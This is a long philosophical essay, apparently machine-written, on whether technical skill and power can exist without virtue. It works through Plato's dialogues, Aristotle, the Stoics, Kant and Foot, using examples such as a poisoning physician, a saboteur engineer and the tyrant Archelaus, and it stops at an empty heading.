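# Whether technological power can be separated from moral character

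## What power, virtue and separation mean

A physician who knows which dose of a drug will heal a patient also knows which dose will kill him. Her medical training would make her an excellent poisoner, and whether she is a good person seems to be a separate matter. Her case is a simple example of the relation between technological power and moral character. Philosophers and theologians have long asked whether an agent can keep gaining power, even until it looks godlike, without becoming good. Greek philosophers argued over this when they discussed craftsmen and tyrants. Jewish, Christian and Muslim thinkers faced the question when they asked what an almighty God could do, and modern writers have asked it about weapons, governments and intelligent machines.

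Aristotle wrote in *Metaphysics* that the medical art can produce both disease and health, which makes it a two-way power, an ability that can produce either of two opposite results. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant compared a physician's rules for a cure with a poisoner's rules for certain death and judged them equal in that "each serves to effect its purpose perfectly". He called such rules imperatives of skill, which tell a person how to reach an end regardless of whether the end is good. He added that parents, who cannot know what their children will one day want, are so anxious to teach them many skills that they commonly neglect to train their judgement about what is worth wanting.

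### The terms

Power is the ability to achieve what one intends. A general, a surgeon and Zeus all have some, but a flood that destroys a town has only force, because it has no intentions. The physician has power over her patient because she knows what the drug does, she has the drug, and he trusts her enough to take it. Her knowledge and the drug belong to technological power, which is power that comes from skill, knowledge of nature and made things. The patient's trust does not, because it is a relation between the two of them that she cannot give to a colleague as she can give him the drug.

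"Skill" here translates the Greek *technē*, which means teachable knowledge of how to produce a certain result. The Greek word covers far more than the English "technology". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne*, the crafts in Plato's dialogues include shoemaking, piloting a ship, generalship, calculation and prophecy, and Socrates mentions medicine far more often than any other. For Plato, a craftsman differs from someone with a mere knack because he can explain what he does. In the *Laws*, the slave doctor works from experience and gives no reasons, while the doctor of free men explains the treatment to his patients. The slave doctor laughs at him for acting as if he wanted to make them doctors. He is partly right, because someone who can explain why a treatment works can teach it, and whoever learns it can use it.

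A virtue, such as justice or courage, is a stable disposition to judge, want and act well. An agent's moral character is the whole of their virtues and vices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle contrasted virtue with skill. The value of a craftsman's work lies in the work itself, so a ship can be good whatever its builder was thinking. An act is virtuous only if the agent knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and does it from a fixed disposition. By this test, a physician who gives a poor patient excellent treatment for fear of scandal has not shown generosity.

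The Greek word for virtue, *aretē*, covers excellence of every kind. Aristotle called health a virtue of the body, as Samuel Baker (2020) points out in *Aristotle on the Nature and Politics of Medicine*, and even listed skill among the virtues of thought. This report concerns the moral virtues, and philosophers disagree about which traits belong among them. Kant classed courage and perseverance with wit and intelligence as gifts of nature, which become harmful if the will that uses them is bad. He used the word "character" for the will that uses these gifts. He had doubts even about self-control, which the ancients praised highly, because he thought a villain's coolness makes him more dangerous and more detestable. Traits like this are borderline cases between virtue and power, since they belong to the person but help him do whatever he has in mind.

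### Why technology sharpens the question

Technological power, unlike bodily strength, can pass from one person to another. A rich man can buy a drug, or the services of someone who knows how to use it. One way love of money may distort medicine, according to Baker, is that doctors will obey paying patients even when this ruins the patients' health. Families can also pass down the art of medicine. Aristotle's father traced both his descent and his art to Machaon, a son of Asclepius, the god of healing, and families with this ancestry were called Asclepiads.

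Theft can also transfer power. Silvio Bär's *The Nature and Characteristics of the Gods in Classical Mythology* (2020) retells Hesiod's myth of Prometheus, a member of an older generation of gods, who steals fire from the Olympians and gives it to human beings. Zeus chains him to a rock, where an eagle torments him, but humans can still use the fire.

Virtue does not pass from one person to another in any of these ways. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that moral virtue comes from habit and that none of it arises by nature, because nothing can form a habit contrary to its nature. A stone thrown upwards ten thousand times will not become accustomed to rising. If he was right, birth alone cannot supply virtue, and neither can money, because a person has to do just acts himself to become just.

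Aristotle held that skill, like virtue, is acquired through practice. People become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, and a son who inherits his mother's medical books still needs years of practice. But a finished drug works in the hands of someone who never studied medicine, whereas nothing that a just person makes or writes down will make its next owner just. The Stoics, a later Greek school, regarded virtue as itself a kind of craft of living, based on an understanding of the universe, which a teacher ought in principle to be able to impart. Even then, the pupil would have to do the understanding, so virtue could not be stolen as a drug can.

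The Hippocratic Oath, an ancient Greek vow for doctors, is one response to this gap. The doctor swears, in Baker's translation, "I will give no deadly drug, even when asked to do so". Baker notes some reason to think the oath was meant to make it safe to teach medicine outside the Asclepiad families. If so, teachers asked for a promise because they could pass on their drugs and doctrine but not their character.

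### Five questions

People who ask whether power and goodness go together may be asking any of five questions, and they easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

- Does full power by definition include goodness?
- Does holding power change its holder's character?
- Do tools carry values of their own?
- Does gaining or keeping power require virtue?
- Does power give its holder duties, rights or standing?

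Suppose a philosopher proves that full power includes goodness, so that a being with omnipotence (unlimited power, though philosophers dispute the exact definition) could not be wicked. The proof would imply nothing about how the physician uses her skills, because she can do a few things very well but is far from having full power.

Whether holding power changes character is a causal question that can only be settled by observing people who hold power, such as physicians or kings. Kant believed that power, riches and honour inspire pride, and often presumption, unless a good will corrects their influence. Even if he was right, and twenty years of obedient patients have made a physician arrogant, her drugs work as well as they did before. Kant's view that power tends to make its holder proud is therefore compatible with his view that skill serves good and bad ends alike.

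The question about tools concerns the drug bottle, not the physician who owns it. A manufacturer can fit the bottle with a cap that small children cannot open, or sell the drug only in quantities too small to kill, and one might fairly say that such a bottle has a concern for safety built into it. But the physician may still be a murderer, and she can get a lethal dose by opening a second bottle.

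The doctor needed teachers to take her on, and she needs patients to keep coming, which they will not do once they know that she has poisoned somebody. Perhaps nobody can practise medicine for long without some honesty. That would tie power to virtue, but only in a limited way. Practising medicine still might not improve her, and a poisoner whom nobody suspects might need only to appear honest. Nor would the tie apply to the thief who takes her drugs, who needs nobody's trust.

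The question about duties, rights and standing is about what ought to be. If a passenger collapses on a ship with only one physician aboard, most people would say that she ought to help because she can. Her ability may give her that duty without making her want to carry it out. Someone might also claim that her knowledge entitles her to overrule the patient, or that it makes her life worth more than his. Those claims need separate arguments, and a person can accept the duty to help while rejecting both.

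Whether objects have values in them doesn't settle whether technological power can be separated from moral character. Even if bottles have no values in them, owning a great many might still change a person.

### Three strengths of separation

The claim that power and goodness are "separable" can be stronger or weaker. The weakest version is that one can in principle exist without the other, so we can describe a skilled and wicked physician without contradiction. One real example proves this, and an opponent would have to show that the description makes no sense. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, is a modern claim of this strength.

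The claim that people often have power without goodness is stronger than the claim that they can. One physician who poisons a patient is almost no evidence for it. We would need to know how many physicians poison people, including those who are never caught. The Hippocratic Oath is poor evidence here, because it shows that its writers thought the danger serious enough to require a vow, but not how often doctors poisoned anyone.

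Other claims concern what is likely under given conditions. Baker observes that Aristotle assumed a doctor should give an account of his work to other doctors. A physician who has to do so works under very different conditions from one whom a government pays to kill prisoners in secret. Skill without goodness might be rare among doctors in general but quite common among those in such a prison.

These claims only partly support one another. Anything common must be possible, but many possible things rarely happen, and a claim about what happens under certain conditions does not give an overall frequency unless one knows how often those conditions hold. So a proof that a very powerful agent could be wicked is not by itself a reason to expect that one will be. Similarly, a survey finding that most powerful people behave decently would not show that power guarantees decency.

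Goodness can also exist without power. Kant thought a good will that achieved nothing because of bad luck would still have its full value in itself. The harder disputes are about power without goodness.

### Two ancient settings

Writers who discuss very great power often use a god as their example, and much depends on which kind of god they mean. Bär describes the gods of Greek myth as human beings with enhanced features. They are taller, heavier and more beautiful than mortals, and they do not age or die. They did not make the world, but came into existence as it was being made.

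The power of the Greek and Roman gods is large, unequal and incomplete. In the *Iliad*, Zeus boasts that if all the other gods hung from a golden rope, he could haul them up together with the earth and the sea. But his wife Hera talks him out of saving his mortal son Sarpedon from a destined death by warning that the other gods would then want to save their own sons. In the same poem, the mortal warrior Diomedes wounds the goddess Aphrodite in battle. The gods' knowledge is also limited. In the *Odyssey*, Athena sets Odysseus's return home in motion without the knowledge of his enemy Poseidon, who is away visiting the Aethiopians. The Roman poet Ovid calls Jupiter, the Roman Zeus, almighty, but in the same passage Jupiter checks the walls of heaven for fire damage.

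The Greek gods behave no better than humans. Ares sleeps with the wife of Hephaestus, and Zeus repeatedly deceives Hera. The ancient philosopher Xenophanes complained that Homer and Hesiod had credited the gods with theft, adultery and deceiving one another. The gods love particular mortals, usually their own children or people with similar talents, but that love can turn to hatred when the mortal fails to show respect. These stories illustrate that great power can go with bad conduct, but they cannot show what complete power would involve because no god in them has it.

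Judaism, Christianity and Islam, the Abrahamic religions, start from one God who has always existed and who created everything else. Believers hold that he is almighty and all-knowing, and also just and loving. This raises the question of whether an almighty being must be good, or whether power and goodness are two perfections that could in principle exist separately. Bär draws the contrast with the Olympians broadly, for students of mythology, and theologians within each religion have disagreed about what "almighty" and "good" mean. Still, the contrast explains why theodicy is a problem for the Abrahamic religions but not for Greek myth. If God has the power to prevent evil and wishes only good, believers have to explain why evil exists. The Olympians raised no such problem, because in the myths Zeus does not love everyone.

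## Skill as a power to do good or harm

Suppose an engineer takes a bribe from a rival firm to ruin the bridge she is designing. She specifies a joint that will pass every inspection and fail in its second winter. Another engineer, honest but incompetent, makes a mistake in his calculations, and his bridge falls too. Most people would call her the worse person, even though she is the more skilled engineer.

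This section tests the modest claim that someone can fully master a skill and still lack virtue. Greek philosophers easily found examples, but they ran into a problem when they supposed that people also learn justice the way they learn engineering. If so, someone who does wrong on purpose should be better at justice than someone who does wrong by mistake.

### The guard and the boxer

In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Polemarchus defines justice as helping friends and harming enemies. Socrates treats this as a skill and asks what it is a skill in. A doctor is best able to help friends and harm enemies when they are ill, and a ship's pilot is best able to do so at sea. Polemarchus eventually says that the just man is useful when people want to keep their money safe. Socrates points out that whoever is best at guarding against a disease is also best at giving it to someone unnoticed,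 and that a good guard of an army is also good at stealing the enemy's plans. So a just man who is good at guarding money must also be good at stealing it. Justice then seems to be an art of theft for the benefit of one's friends, and Polemarchus admits that he no longer knows what he meant.

In Plato's *Republic*, Polemarchus lets Socrates treat justice as one skill among others, and is led to the conclusion that a just person who is good at guarding money is also good at stealing it. Aristotle later denied that justice is a skill. The Stoics held that it is one, but that nobody who has it could use it to steal.

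Plato's *Gorgias* raises a similar puzzle about teachers. Gorgias, who teaches public speaking, boasts that a good speaker could beat a real doctor in a contest to become a city's physician. He then defends his profession in advance by comparing it to teaching boxing. If a man learns to box and then hits his father, Gorgias says, people should not hate the boxing teacher or drive him out of the city, because he taught the skill for use against enemies and wrongdoers and only the pupil misused it.

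Socrates asks whether Gorgias would also teach justice to a pupil who arrived without knowing what it was, and Gorgias says he would. Socrates replies that someone who has learned building is a builder and someone who has learned music is a musician, so someone who has learned justice must be just. He adds that a just man never wants to do wrong. If he is right, none of Gorgias's pupils could misuse what Gorgias taught them, and Gorgias had no need to excuse the teacher for such misuse.

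The weak point in Socrates' argument is his comparison of learning justice with learning to build. A builder who has not built anything for years is still a builder because he still knows how. If learning justice only gave a pupil the ability to act justly, he might never use it. Socrates needs learning justice to make the pupil want to act justly as well, but learning to build does not make anyone want to build.

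Plato had another reply to Gorgias. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates says in the same dialogue that a real craft differs from a mere knack partly in seeking the welfare of whatever it deals with. A doctor who poisons a patient would then not be practising medicine. But this only changes what we call her actions, and the bridge in the earlier example would still fall even if the engineer no longer counted as practising engineering.

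### The argument of the Hippias Minor

Plato's *Hippias Minor*, a short dialogue, takes the puzzle furthest. Hippias, a travelling teacher, has just lectured on Homer, and he ranks the truthful Achilles above the lying Odysseus. Socrates gets him to agree that the most reliable liar about arithmetic is a good arithmetician, since an ignorant man who tried to give a false answer might hit on the right one by accident. They then turn to whether people who do wrong voluntarily are better than those who do it involuntarily. In the translation on Perseus, a digital library of classical texts, Socrates reaches his conclusion by these steps:

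1. To run fast is to run well. A man who runs slowly on purpose is therefore a better runner than one who cannot help it.
2. The same is true of the rest of the body. A wrestler who lets himself fall is better than one who cannot stay up, and anyone would rather have feet that limp on purpose than feet that limp against his will.
3. It is also true of instruments and animals. The better rudder is the one with which a man steers badly only if he means to.
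4. It is true of trained minds. An archer who misses on purpose has the better mind for archery, and a doctor who harms patients on purpose knows more medicine than one who harms them by mistake.
5. Justice is a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both. So the more powerful and wiser soul is the more just.
6. That soul is also the better one, and it is more able to do both good and disgraceful things. When it does wrong, it does so voluntarily, while a bad soul does wrong involuntarily.
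7. A good man is a man with a good soul.

It follows that whoever does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Hippias says he cannot agree. Socrates says he cannot agree with himself either, though the conclusion seems to follow from the argument. The dialogue ends without either of them saying which step to give up.

Hippias agrees that the man who errs on purpose is better "in running", and again "in the case of archery". Being good at archery is not the same as being good, but Socrates drops these qualifications when he turns to the soul as a whole. Hippias then objects that it would be terrible if voluntary wrongdoers were better. He weakens his own position, however, by agreeing that justice must be either power or knowledge, which leaves out what a just person wants.

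One of Socrates' examples shows the problem. He says that people would prefer to own slaves who make mistakes and do mischief on purpose rather than by accident, because such slaves are better fitted for their duties. Hippias agrees, but an owner would surely want a slave who both could and would do the work. Forced to choose between a saboteur and a bungler, he might well take the bungler, whom he could at least supervise. The firm that hired the bribed engineer would have the same preferences about its engineers.

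Some readers try to avoid the conclusion by pointing to the words "if there be such a man". Plato's Socrates often argues that nobody does wrong willingly, and if he is right, the description fits no one. On this view, the engineer took the money because she was mistaken about what was good for her. But the argument would still imply that anyone who did wrong on purpose would be better than everyone who does it by accident, so one of its premises must be rejected.

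Tankha (1990), in *The Analogy Between Virtue and Crafts in Plato's Early Dialogues*, suggests that Plato could keep the idea that virtue is knowledge if it is knowledge of oneself. Every craft has its own subject, and the engineer's is steel and stone, which she can use against other people. Self-knowledge aims at the good of the person who has it, and Tankha considers it the one craft that nobody can misuse. But a swindler may know his own charm and weaknesses very well and use that knowledge to swindle. Tankha's suggestion therefore works only if self-knowledge includes knowing what is good for oneself, and if nobody who has that knowledge can act against it.

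### Aristotle's answer

Aristotle criticised the dialogue in Book 5 of *Metaphysics*. He thought the example of the feet was misleading because a man who limps on purpose is only imitating a limp. Someone who made himself lame on purpose would presumably be worse than someone who was lame against his will, and the same goes for character. The engineer would only be imitating bad engineering if she drew a weak joint on a blackboard to warn her students, but she really did bad engineering when she took money to ruin the bridge.

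In Book 9 of *Metaphysics*, Aristotle explained why a skill can serve opposite purposes by contrasting skills with the powers of lifeless things. Something hot can only heat, but medicine can produce either health or disease. The doctor works from an account of what health is, and anyone who understands health also understands its absence. Aristotle did not think this account was neutral between the two, because it is about health in its own right and about disease only as the absence of health.

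Aristotle argued that a doctor's skill does not determine whether he cures a patient or makes him ill. When something hot meets something it can heat, the first must heat the second. If skill worked the same way, a doctor who met a patient would have to cure him and make him ill at the same time, which is impossible. "There must, then, be something else that decides", Aristotle wrote, and he identified this as desire or choice. When the doctor decisively wants one of the two results, and the patient is present and in a suitable condition, the doctor will produce that result.

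Scholars disagree about what the skill itself contributes. Many scholars read Aristotle as treating medicine as a single power with two products, healing and harming. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) rejects this reading. It argues that exercising medical knowledge is only having the nature of health or disease clearly in mind. On this account, the doctor reasons from that knowledge to a treatment, and desire moves the doctor to act. The article draws on a passage in *On the Soul* where Aristotle observes that someone who knows medicine may not be healing anybody, and concludes that something other than knowledge must be in control.

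The two readings agree that an engineer's knowledge does not determine what she will do with it. On the common reading, her skill can make bridges stand or fall, and her greed determines which. On the 2026 reading, she knows from her skill what makes a joint hold and therefore what would make it fail, but the skill does nothing until she wants something. The 2026 reading separates skill from character more sharply, because it treats desire as a cause in its own right and not just as something that directs the skill toward one result or the other.

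Her case also raises a doubt about treating harm as a mere lack of something good. A bridge can fall in countless ways, and the bungler caused a collapse without trying. But making a joint that passes inspection and then fails in a chosen winter takes as much precision as making one that lasts a century. Aristotle could answer that she still relies on her knowledge of what holds a bridge up. That seems right, but expert harm is then much more than the absence of a good result.

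In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle stated a difference between skill and virtue that the *Hippias Minor* had missed. In a skill, someone who errs willingly is preferable to someone who errs unwillingly, but the reverse is true in practical wisdom and the virtues. If an engineer meant her bridge to fall, its collapse is no evidence that she lacks ability, but it is strong evidence that she is unjust, and we would think better of her if it had been an accident.

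Aristotle also explained how someone can go wrong morally without losing technical knowledge. Pleasure and pain do not affect the judgement that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles, but they can destroy a person's judgement about what to do, because someone ruined by pleasure no longer sees what he ought to be acting for. Similarly, a bribe may change what an engineer thinks a bridge is worth, but it does not change her knowledge of geometry.

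Her intelligence still needs explaining, since she planned the sabotage well. Aristotle accepted that a clever bad man will work out how to get what he aims at. Such a man has in one sense deliberated correctly, but he has brought a great evil on himself, so Aristotle refused to call this excellence in deliberation.

Aristotle defined cleverness as the ability to hit whatever target one sets up. People praise it when the target is noble and call it villainy when the target is bad. He held that practical wisdom includes cleverness but is not the same thing, because virtue makes people aim at the right target and practical wisdom makes them take the right means. He concluded that nobody can have practical wisdom without being good, or be fully good without practical wisdom. A naturally kind person without judgement is like a strong man who cannot see, and who falls harder because of his strength.

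Aristotle reserves the phrase "practical wisdom" for good people, so the engineer lacks it by definition, but this does not obviously mean that she lacks any ability. Aristotle thought she did, because she had failed to see something about how to live. A reader who doubts that there are truths of this kind will say that she sees perfectly well and simply wants other things. The two sides disagree about what practical wisdom is, but neither denies that she is clever or that her cleverness is effective.

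In the first book of *Politics*, Aristotle wrote that a human being is the best of animals when complete but the worst when cut off from law and justice, because armed injustice is the harshest. He thought people are born with arms meant for practical wisdom and virtue but can very easily use them for the opposite. His word for "arms" is usually taken to cover natural gifts such as intelligence and speech as well as weapons. Technical training could fairly be added, since an engineer who wants to damage a bridge might do more harm, and avoid being caught for longer, than she could without it.

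### The Stoic skill of living

The Stoics kept the premise, which Aristotle had given up, that virtue is a craft. Zeno, the school's founder, spoke of a craft that cures the diseases of the soul, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Chrysippus, a later head of the school, called practical judgement a craft concerned with life. They therefore had to explain why a master of virtue could not live badly on purpose, as a master archer can miss on purpose.

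This is partly because of what the craft is for. An archer may want to miss because he cares about something besides hitting the target, such as a bet he has made against himself. Someone who has mastered living has no further purpose that living badly could serve, because the skill covers everything worth aiming at. In Cicero's *On Ends*, the Stoic Cato says that wisdom is therefore less like medicine or navigation than like acting or dancing, where the end is the performance itself. A wise person tries to stay healthy, but he finds the good in how he tries rather than in being healthy.

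This comparison is not enough on its own, because a dancer can stumble on purpose to embarrass her partner, even though dancing has no product outside itself. Cato admitted that the comparison was imperfect, but his reason was that every virtuous act involves all the virtues, while a dance movement need not include every step. To rule out the deliberate stumble, the Stoics also needed their claim that the soul has no separate part where desires could oppose reason. They held that an emotion such as fear of illness expresses a belief, here that health is good, and they thought this belief false because only virtue is good. On their view, someone who really knew that only virtue is good would have no desire that a bribe could satisfy.

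On this view, the engineer took the money because she believed that money was good. Though she is an expert at building bridges, she lacks skill in the craft of living, and she made a mistake in it just as the man in the next valley did when he got his sums wrong. The Stoics could accept what Socrates told Hippias about crafts, including justice, and still deny that anyone who has mastered justice ever does wrong voluntarily.

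Socrates and the Stoics escape the puzzle only if they were right about the mind. Plato came to think that Socrates was wrong, and explained people's failure to do what they know to be good by giving the soul non-rational parts. The Stoics explained the same failure as a change of judgement: an engineer believes at noon that the bridge must stand, and by midnight she believes that the money matters more. That may describe some people, but many who have done something shabby would say that they knew better at the time. And if every wrong act counts as proof of ignorance, it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

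The Stoic skill of living also fails Aristotle's test for a skill, which is that it can produce opposite results. Like medicine, it is systematic and, in principle, teachable, but medicine can harm as well as heal, while the skill of living can produce only good. Aristotle and the Stoics would therefore agree that the engineer knows how to build a bridge, and would disagree mainly about what to call her fault. Aristotle would say that vice has spoiled both what she wants and what she sees, and the Stoics would say that she has made a mistake about what is good.

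### The cool villain and the good speller

Kant's example of the cool villain goes beyond the learned skills in the Greek examples, running and medicine, because coolness looks like part of who a person is. Kant admitted that self-control even seems to be part of a person's inner worth, but he still denied that it is good without qualification.

Kant thought that coolness makes a villain more detestable as well as more dangerous. The added danger depends on what the villain is likely to achieve, but the second claim does not depend on whether he succeeds. If one engineer loosened a bolt in a drunken rage and another spent six calm months designing a collapse, we would probably condemn the second more harshly, even if an inspector caught both in time. Her self-control counts against her, though on Socrates' argument it would count in her favour. Aristotle could accept this and still consider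 temperance a virtue, because he thought a temperate person must want the right things, not just stay calm.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot restated Aristotle's point in her essay "Virtues and Vices" (1978) without having to say what involuntary vice would be. She imagined somebody who misspells a word on a blackboard to explain a point. If a listener doubts that he can spell, he can remove the doubt by answering, "I did it deliberately". Somebody accused of injustice or cowardice cannot defend himself that way. Foot concluded that a virtue, unlike a skill, is not a mere capacity, because it must actually engage the will. Somebody who could be generous but never wants to be is not a generous person, whereas a builder on holiday is still a builder.

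Committing a murder for gain takes nerve, but people hesitate to call that nerve a virtue. Foot suggested an explanation by comparing courage to a poison. Just as a poison may not act as a poison in a particular place, courage may not act as a virtue in a murderer. Kant's view was different, since he did not count courage as good without qualification in anyone. Foot's comparison explains why we admire courage in general but are reluctant to praise it in the murderer. It does not show that he has less nerve than a firefighter, and he may do a job that requires nerve just as well.

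Foot's test gives the plainest account of the engineer. If she says "I meant it to fall," she answers the charge of incompetence by admitting something much worse. Such a case is possible, and her design is as exact as an honest one, which is enough to establish that a person can have a skill in full and lack virtue. The Stoics did not show otherwise. They showed at most that the skill of living would be an exception, and nobody needs that skill to design a bridge, whether or not it is meant to stand.

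## Whether doing whatever one likes is real power

The bribed engineer's bridge fell in its second winter, as she had planned, and she kept the money. On any ordinary understanding, she had power over what happened. Socrates would ask whether she got what she wanted. In Plato's *Gorgias*, he argues that tyrants and successful public speakers, whom most Athenians thought extremely powerful, have the least power of anyone in their cities. He claims that nobody has real power without knowing what is good for himself. If he is right, a person with enormous means and bad aims may not be powerful.

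### Polus and the tyrant he envies

After Gorgias runs into difficulty over whether he teaches justice, his young admirer Polus takes over the conversation. Socrates tells Polus that public speaking is a form of flattery, and that it is to justice what cookery is to medicine. If children had to judge between a cook and a doctor, he says, the doctor would starve. Polus responds by pointing to what public speaking can do, rather than trying to show that it is a real craft. He says speakers are like tyrants because they kill, rob and exile anyone they please. Socrates answers that these people do almost nothing they want, although they do whatever they think best. Polus calls this monstrous and absurd.

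A little later, Polus gives his best example, Archelaus, the king of Macedonia, who was the son of a slave woman and had no right to the throne. Archelaus invited his uncle Alcetas to stay, promising to restore him to power, then got Alcetas and his son drunk, drove them away by night in a wagon and killed them. He then drowned his seven-year-old half-brother, now the rightful heir, in a well and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose. Polus adds sarcastically that Archelaus must be the most miserable man in Macedonia, and that some Athenians, beginning with Socrates, would rather be any other Macedonian.

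A. Scholtz, in his notes to the *Gorgias*, considers this portrait harsh. There is evidence that Archelaus was legitimate, and Macedonian claimants commonly murdered their rivals because the kingdom had no law of succession. But Polus's argument requires only that such a man be possible, and Socrates does not dispute the story. Socrates says he cannot tell whether Archelaus is happy without knowing him, and that he could not tell whether even the king of Persia is happy without knowing how educated and just the king is.

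### The argument in steps

Brown and Shaw (2024), in *Socrates and Coherent Desire*, identify four claims that Polus accepts and that cannot all be true. He thinks that power is the ability to do what one wants, and that doing what one wants is the same as doing what one thinks best. He also thinks that power is good for whoever has it. But he admits that a person without intelligence harms himself by doing what he thinks best. A powerful fool would then have something that is both good and bad for him. Socrates proposes that Polus should stop equating what people want with what they think best, and argues for this as follows:

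1. Power is good for the person who has it, and consists in being able to do what he wants.
2. When people do one thing for the sake of another, they want the end and not the means as such. A patient who drinks a bitter medicine wants health, and a merchant who risks a sea voyage wants wealth.
3. The ends that people want are things that are really good for them. They kill or exile someone only because they suppose that they will be better off.
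4. A tyrant who is wrong about this, and is worse off after the killing, has done what seemed best to him but not what he wanted.
5. A tyrant can therefore do whatever seems best to him and still lack great power.

Suppose a king's loyal adviser has enemies who forge letters that make him look like a traitor. The king reads the letters and orders the adviser's execution, and the guards obey within the hour. The king wanted the man dead only to keep his throne. But the adviser was the one person who could have warned him of a real plot, and by spring the plotters have overthrown him. If the king had known the letters were forged, he would have stopped the execution. It seems fair to say that he did what he thought best but did not get what he wanted.

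Now suppose that the adviser really was a traitor. The execution ends the plot, and the king goes on robbing his subjects contentedly for thirty years. He was right about the means, so Socrates has to say that he was wrong about the end, and that a secure life of robbery was not good for him. *Desire and Great Power in the Gorgias* distinguishes whether such an act is an effective means from whether its end is worth pursuing. Archelaus was very good at choosing means, so the case against him has to be that his ends were not worth pursuing.

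Wolfsdorf (2008) argues in *Gorgias 466a4–468e5* that Socrates is concerned only with means at this stage. Socrates lets Polus count health and wealth as good things alongside wisdom, although in other dialogues he denies that health and wealth are always good. He doesn't need to settle that question here, because a person can be mistaken about how to get rich whether or not riches are good. On Wolfsdorf's reading, Socrates proves a modest, plausible claim, but it applies to the deceived king and not to Archelaus.

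### Whether power has to benefit its holder

Polus could have escaped Socrates' argument by denying that power is always good for the person who has it. Some critics accuse Socrates of cheating by building a benefit into the meaning of the word "power". Wolfsdorf replies that Socrates gets this meaning from Polus, who is asked whether he means by power something good for its holder and says that of course he does. Polus has been recommending public speaking to ambitious young men, and he could hardly recommend it for a power that might ruin them.

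Polus and anyone else who envies the powerful must therefore accept the premise, but a person who merely wants to describe a tyrant can reject it. If power is the ability to achieve what one intends, the deceived king had power over his adviser's life but not over the plot. Neither fact depends on whether his power did him any good. Brown and Shaw accept that "power" has both senses and find both later in the dialogue. Socrates can grant that tyrants can do as they see fit and deny only that their power is worth having.

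Socrates asks Polus to imagine him walking into a crowded marketplace with a dagger under his arm and announcing that he has become a tyrant. He could kill anyone he chose and, by similar means, burn the docks and the warships. Polus objects that this is not great power, because the city would certainly punish Socrates. Polus thereby admits that the ability to destroy things is not enough and that the results must also suit the destroyer. The dagger is a small piece of technological power, available to anyone who can buy one, and Socrates is right that it would not make its owner enviable. But Archelaus controls the courts, and the dagger example gives Polus no reason to stop defining great power as the ability to do harm and get away with it.

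### Whether "want" changes its meaning

The claim that people want good things can mean that they want whatever they believe is good (the *de dicto* reading) or that they want the things that really are good (the *de re* reading). Polus has little reason to deny the first. According to Wolfsdorf, Kevin McTighe argued in 1984 that Socrates gets Polus to agree to the *de dicto* reading and then draws a conclusion that needs the *de re* one. The king believed that his adviser's death would be good for him, so on the *de dicto* reading he wanted it. Socrates can deny this only by switching to the *de re* reading, which depends on whether the death really was good for the king.

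Barney, in *Plato on the Desire for the Good*, traces the trouble to an ambiguous remark. Socrates says that we want to kill or exile people if doing so is beneficial, and do not want to if it is harmful. Archelaus might well agree, meaning that he wants to commit a murder only when he expects to gain by it. Socrates means that if a murder brought Archelaus no real gain, he did not want to commit it. But then it is hard to explain why he did, since his "thinking it best" would have to do everything a desire does without being a desire.

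McTighe concluded that the argument is *ad hominem*, meaning that Socrates aims it at Polus personally, to shatter his confidence in his own wisdom. On this reading, Plato need not have believed a bad argument, but we are left with no reason to think that tyrants are weak. According to Wolfsdorf, Roslyn Weiss (1992) also found the later steps invalid. She thought Socrates was leading Polus, step by step, away from his admiration for killing, robbing and banishing people. Her reading explains Socrates' purpose, but a reader who never shared that admiration still has no proof that tyrants are weak.

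Terry Penner (1991) defended both the argument's reasoning and its conclusion. He pointed out that parents want what is best for their children, and that only a very obtuse parent would expect this to be the same as whatever the parent thinks best. Perhaps people also want what is really best for themselves, even when they are wrong about what it is. Penner added that Socrates counts an action's consequences as part of the action. On that view, the king wanted an execution that would save his throne, and he never got one. "Want" then keeps the same meaning throughout the argument, so the conclusion follows.

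But Penner's reading makes the king's behaviour harder to understand. Parents who want what is best for their son may also want a particular school for him, and this second want explains why they pay the fees, even if the school makes him miserable. Brown and Shaw also pose a dilemma for Penner. If wanting something depends on how things really are, thinking something best may too, in which case tyrants would not even do what they think best. If only wanting depends on how things really are, Penner has to explain why.

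Brown and Shaw start from an everyday remark. When a friend speaks scornfully of a colleague he has long cherished, we may tell him that he does not really think that, meaning that he would take it back if he considered everything else he believes. Similarly, they hold that what a person wants is what would seem best to him if he made all his beliefs and desires consistent. The king would not learn by reflecting that the letters were forged, but he would learn what he wanted the execution for. If Socrates kept questioning him, he would eventually say that he wanted to live well, which the execution did not help him do.

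This reading preserves more of Socrates' argument than the others do. The want is the tyrant's own, because it rests on attitudes he already has, but he can still be badly wrong about how to satisfy it. The reading also explains why Socrates says that tyrants have the *least* power. Most people avoid serious injustice, if only because they fear punishment. Tyrants have no such fear, so if everyone deep down wants to act justly, tyrants act against their own wants more than anyone else does.

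But Socrates' only ground for thinking that everyone wants this is that everyone he has questioned does. Brown and Shaw acknowledge that he has not questioned everyone, and consider it a strength of his view that experience could prove him wrong. A tyrant whose beliefs and desires were all consistent and all cruel would prove him wrong. In *Mere Appearances*, Storey finds a broader claim in the *Gorgias* and two other dialogues, that what appears good is typically not good. If that were true, people who do whatever seems best to them would usually go wrong, but this broader claim needs at least as much defence as the claim about tyrants.

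Barney offers a milder solution. She thinks Plato's point is that desire, like belief, aims to get something right. Someone who wants pepper and reaches for the salt really does reach for it, but he makes a mistake. Archelaus could likewise have a real but mistaken desire to kill his rivals. This is easier to believe than Penner's account because it leaves the tyrant with a motive. Polus is also partly right on this reading, since Archelaus gets the deaths he desires and fails only to get the good he expected from them.

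*Power, Getting What You Want, and Happiness* defends Socrates' argument as valid and holds that he uses both "power" and "want" just as Polus does. Another doubt is whether people always act for the sake of something they think good. *Psychic Conflict and Intrinsic Value in the Gorgias* observes that Socrates seems to assume this with Polus but acknowledges mental conflict when he talks to Callicles. A king might kill his adviser in a rage while knowing that he will regret it. Socrates could still call him weak, but for lacking self-control rather than knowledge.

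### From one's own good to justice

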